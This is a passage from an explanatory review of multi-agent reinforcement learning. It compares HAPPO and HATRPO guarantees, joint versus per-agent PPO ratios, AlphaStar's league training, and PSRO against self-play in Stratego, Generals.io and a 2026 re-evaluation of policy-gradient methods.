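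In StarCraft battles, all the methods that Kuba and colleagues compared won 100% of the time, so the results didn't show which was better. On simulated robots with up to 17 agents, each controlling part of the body, HATRPO and HAPPO beat IPPO and MAPPO, two widely used multi-agent versions of PPO. HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents, and it also beat HAPPO on almost every task. Updating the agents in a fixed order or making them share one network reduced performance.

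Later papers qualify the guarantee in several ways:

- It covers a whole round of updates, not each agent's step. *B2MAPO* (2024) points out that the shared reward can fall when a particular agent updates, even if every policy changes only a little.
- It fails when agents share network parameters, according to *FP3O* (2023), because updating one agent also changes the others. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, find that sharing within groups is enough to make the carried ratios wrong.
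- HATRPO gives every agent the same KL limit, including agents with little to gain. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) instead divides a joint limit among them.
- Finite data weaken it. *TeamTR* (2026), which applies updates in turn to teams of language models, gives a bound that holds with high probability and subtracts terms for estimation error. One of these shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. With two agents, 10,000 samples each, 95% confidence, a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages clipped at 1, it comes to about 6.

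### Joint ratios or one ratio per agent?

When agents share a reward, another way to get a guarantee is to treat the whole team as one agent. The single-agent bound then applies directly, as *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) explains, but this requires a joint ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios. IPPO and MAPPO instead use a separate ratio for each agent.

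Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, compare using a joint ratio with combining agents' rewards in the advantage. At the start of an update, when every ratio is 1, multiplying in another agent's ratio has the same average effect on the learning direction as adding that agent's reward to the advantage. If all agents already use the team's total reward, switching to a joint ratio only makes the average step $n$ times as large.

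The difference appears after several learning steps on the same data, once the ratios have moved away from 1 and the variance of their product multiplies. Zhao and Li tested this in four simulated games, after adjusting for the difference in step size. With ordinary PPO settings, joint and separate ratios did equally well with up to 160 agents, but joint ratios did 4% to 8% worse with 320. With a learning rate 50 times as high and smaller batches, PPO clipped 20% to 45% of the joint ratios in the largest games but none of the separate ones.

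They also trained 196 traffic signals on a simulated street grid, where each signal had its own reward. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Rewards in each signal's advantage | Ratio | Team reward | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Separate | 1,657 | 301 seconds |
| Its own | Joint | 1,071 | 946 seconds |
| All 196 | Separate | 1,068 | 969 seconds |

The traffic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the joint ratio, whose variance Zhao and Li blame for the failure in the second row. By their theorem, the last two rows have the same average learning direction at the start of each update. Both add up the rewards of all 196 signals, and the version with separate ratios fails just as badly, so the noise from adding up so many rewards could explain most of the failure.

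The choice of rewards can also determine what the agents learn. One of the simulated games resembles the prisoner's dilemma above, because an action that benefits one agent harms its neighbours. Agents that learned from their own rewards ended with a team reward of −159, compared with 158 when each agent's advantage included its neighbours' rewards. Including neighbours' rewards is an option only when the agents have a common goal.

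Zhao and Li's case against joint ratios doesn't carry over directly to HAPPO. Their analysis covers ratios that all change together during learning, whereas HAPPO's carried ratios come from agents that have already finished updating. The equivalence also holds only while every ratio is 1, before any agent has updated. In the example with two means, agent 2 initially does better by lowering its mean, because agent 1's is −0.25. After agent 1 has moved to 0.75, agent 2 does better by raising its mean, and the carried ratio gives it this information.

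Reweighting the recorded games still adds variance. With 17 agents, the estimate for the last one to update uses a product of 16 ratios. If each ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, its average square is at most 1.04, and the average square of the product is at most $1.04^{16}\approx1.87$. In the worst case, the estimate is about as precise as one from half as many new games.

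## Do population methods beat simpler training?

MATRL and HAPPO keep only the current policy for each agent. PSRO also keeps the old ones, which requires extra games to fill in the payoff table and a new round of training for each policy it adds. This extra work can be worthwhile in games where strategies beat each other in cycles, because the learner has to keep beating old opponents as well as the latest one. Several famous game-playing systems also trained against past opponents. But in the largest direct test so far, on two-player zero-sum games, PSRO did much worse than training a single policy against itself.

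### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" of twelve learners, four for each of the game's three races. All of them regularly add frozen copies of themselves to a shared population, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. The learners have three roles:

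- The three main agents play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- The three main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. Once they win more than 70% of their games, or run out of time, they start again from a policy that imitates humans.
- The six league exploiters play against all past players and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

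Main agents meet a past player more often the more they lose to it. The probability is proportional to $(1-w)^p$, where $w$ is the agent's win rate against that player and $p$ controls how strongly the sampling favours hard opponents. With $p=2$ and win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three players, the agent meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

Like PSRO, the league stores frozen policies, estimates their payoffs against one another and trains learners against mixtures of them. But it weights opponents by each learner's own win rates instead of by solving a meta-game. Vinyals and colleagues computed the league's Nash equilibrium only to check progress. The main agents also never stop training, so they don't produce a finished best response to a fixed mixture, and PSRO's convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

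AlphaStar's final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Some of that strength came from human data, since every learner started by imitating 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone outranked 84% of players. The final test added only 30 games per race, played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test doesn't directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

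Their smaller experiments give better evidence about the population itself. The table compares four ways of choosing opponents for main agents, without exploiters. Elo measures playing strength, and the last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
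| Past players, equally weighted | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past players, harder ones more often | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half current agents, half harder past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play were almost as strong as those trained with the best mixture but forgot much more. Training only against past players prevented the forgetting but made the agents much weaker. Adding main exploiters to the best mixture raised its Elo to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, because exploiters are extra learners.

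Cycles were common in the league. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors triples that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents had trained to avoid such cycles, so the low count doesn't show that self-play alone would have avoided them.

A league is also hard to reproduce on a smaller scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used one main agent and four exploiters. League training kept improving the agent, but the league's strategies remained limited in variety and strength.

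### Stratego with and without a population

Pipeline PSRO, which trains several levels of responses in parallel, follows PSRO much more closely than AlphaStar does. In 2020, McAleer and colleagues tested it on Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight hidden pieces. After 820,000 games, it won 81% of the time against one existing program and 65% to 70% against three others, for an average of 71%. These opponents were weak, since existing programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players.

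McAleer and colleagues also found that new responses gained less against the population's equilibrium as training went on. This suggests progress, but weaker responses would produce the same pattern. They didn't report a self-play agent for comparison in Barrage, and they doubted that self-play could work in Stratego because it fails in smaller games.

Self-play has since done very well in the full game of Stratego. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash, which learned by playing against itself, had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, then built a superhuman agent by combining self-play with search during play.

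The same approach works in at least one real-time strategy game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a policy against only its current self, with no human data and no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings of the public two-player ladder. A population therefore isn't necessary for superhuman play in Generals.io, although one might still have helped. Earlier versions of the policy did influence the deployed agent, because its network parameters were a running average over training.

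### How can a single policy avoid cycling?

Successful self-play methods usually add regularisation, which rewards the policy for staying random or for changing slowly. Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023, does both. At each decision, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

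Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $\rho$ is a fixed reference policy, usually one that chooses every action equally often. The second term pulls the policy towards $\rho$, and the third limits how far it moves in one step.

In the A, B, C game, with $\alpha=0.1$ and small enough steps, two players who update this way settle at 71% A, 12% B and 17% C without storing any old policies. Exploitability is then 0.046. The pull towards $\rho$ keeps the players slightly away from the equilibrium of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 cuts exploitability to about 0.005, but requires smaller steps.

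PPO has similar parts, since it usually includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness, and its clipping discourages large changes to the policy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because of poor settings. Popular libraries set the entropy bonus between 0 and 0.01, but the best average results in the paper's experiments came from values between 0.05 and 0.2.

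### The 2026 re-evaluation

They hypothesised that well-tuned policy-gradient methods of this kind would match or beat deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation. Counterfactual regret minimisation solves a game by reducing regret separately at each decision. The hypothesis covers only two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

They used five such games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see the opponent's moves. In one version, a player who tries an occupied square must choose another, and in the "abrupt" version the player loses the turn. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states (distinct situations as a player sees them). Leduc poker, which appears in 21 of the 24 earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues list, has 936.

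Despite this size, they calculated exploitability exactly:

1. The program multiplies each player's own action probabilities along every possible sequence of that player's moves. This is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree.
2. It calculates what each of player 1's sequences would earn against player 2's policy. It generates the payoffs as it needs them, because storing them all would take too much memory.
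3. It works backwards from the end of the game and picks player 1's best action in every information state, which gives the value of an exact best response.
4. It does the same for player 2 and averages the two players' possible gains.

The whole calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because some combinations may have reached the top five by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole project took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

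The last column of the table gives PPO's lowest and highest average results against each method across the five games, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Method | Approach | Exploitability | PPO's average result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Regularised policy gradients | Lowest, about equal | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| R-NaD | The regularised self-play method behind DeepNash | Sometimes close, usually higher | not given |
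| NFSP | Fictitious play with neural networks | Sometimes close, usually higher | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| PSRO | Double oracle with neural networks | Mostly uncompetitive | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in every game | 0.18 to 0.52 |

In each of the four tic-tac-toe and Hex games, the highest exploitability among the best tenth of PSRO's first-stage settings was between 0.72 and 0.80. An exploitability of 1, the maximum, means that the best responses always win.

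PSRO's main success was in ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player in this game has a deterministic policy that always wins, so exploitability falls to zero as soon as the first player finds such a policy. The game suits PSRO, whose learned responses are usually deterministic.

### What can PSRO's defenders reply?

Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original 2017 version of PSRO, and acknowledge that any of its many successors might do better. Global PSRO, for example, did much better than PSRO with Nash in 13-card Goofspiel. That experiment included only population methods, so it doesn't show how Global PSRO would compare with PPO.

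The choice of response oracle may also have hurt PSRO's results. PSRO used DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, but it could have used PPO. The comparison therefore tests both the use of a population and the choice of training algorithm. Giving PSRO the same PPO learner would separate their effects.

The starting values for the search may have favoured policy gradients too. The starting entropy bonus for policy gradients came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent that included two of the five games, while PSRO's settings mostly came from software examples and defaults. The search varied each number from one eighth to eight times its starting value, which reduces any advantage but may not remove it.

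The comparison also depends on what the training budget covers. Rudolph and colleagues give the limit only as 10 million steps, which is enough for one million games if each lasts ten moves. PSRO's default settings were 1,000 training games per response and 1,000 games per payoff entry. If the limit covers only training, PSRO can add 500 policies for each player. If it also covers the payoff table, PSRO can add only about 30, because a 30-by-30 table alone takes 900,000 games.

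Training each response for longer, with 2,500 to 160,000 games instead of 125 to 8,000, made PSRO worse. The highest exploitability among the best tenth of settings rose to between 0.88 and 0.97. The fixed budget of 10 million steps may explain this. At ten moves per game, training two responses for 160,000 games each takes 3.2 million steps, so the budget allows only three rounds. Early tests suggested that all seven algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run could change the gaps between them.

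But more accurate responses might not be enough. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in the abrupt version, whereas a form of counterfactual regret minimisation had got below 0.001 in both. They didn't run double oracle with exact responses, though that would be the most informative test of PSRO's basic design.

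Another reply is that some users need more than one strong policy. A designer looking for weaknesses in a system needs varied opponents, and an economist studying a market needs to know how several strategies interact. In games with partners, training against a mixture can prepare an agent for unfamiliar players, as in the laser-tag experiment, and keeping old programs helped ASRO write better solvers for the tour problems. The 2026 results don't count against these uses, because they measure only how exploitable the final policy is in two-player zero-sum games.

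### How can a comparison mislead?

Many studies plot exploitability against the number of rounds, but the computation per round can vary widely. Comparing methods by rounds is reasonable when each best response is computed exactly, as in the Virtual Double Oracle experiments, but not when methods train their responses for different lengths of time.

In a hypothetical example, three methods reach the same exploitability in a two-player game. PSRO trains each response for 10,000 games and plays 1,000 games per payoff entry. The second method keeps a population without a payoff table and trains each response for 25,000 games. The third trains a single policy by self-play.

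| Method | Rounds | Training games | Payoff-table games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 30 | 600,000 | 900,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Population without a table | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Self-play | none | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 |

The population method without a payoff table needs the fewest rounds, PSRO needs the fewest training games, and self-play needs the fewest games overall. PSRO needs the most games overall, but it would need the fewest if the games used to fill its payoff table weren't counted. McAleer and colleagues didn't count these games when they compared PSRO with Self-Play PSRO. This favored PSRO, so it can't explain Self-Play PSRO's lead.

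The order could change again with different settings. If PSRO played only 100 games per entry, it would need 690,000 games and would come first, as long as the noisier table didn't lead to extra rounds.

Experiments with exact oracles in small games don't show how much training a learned response needs or how inaccurate it can be. Small games also test a different skill from large ones. A learner in Leduc poker sees the same few situations repeatedly and has to get its action probabilities almost exactly right, while a learner in a large game has to play well in situations it has never seen.

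In larger games, a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the gap between that bound and the true value can differ between policies. This can rank policies in the wrong order. If two policies have true exploitabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and the trained opponent finds 90% of the first but only 50% of the second, the estimates are 0.27 and 0.20, so the second policy wrongly appears less exploitable.

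Matches against people have a similar limitation, since a person may never find the best response. Repeated matches are still a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games. One of the two strongest Generals.io players had 256 games to look for a weakness in the agent that Straka and colleagues trained, and won 67.
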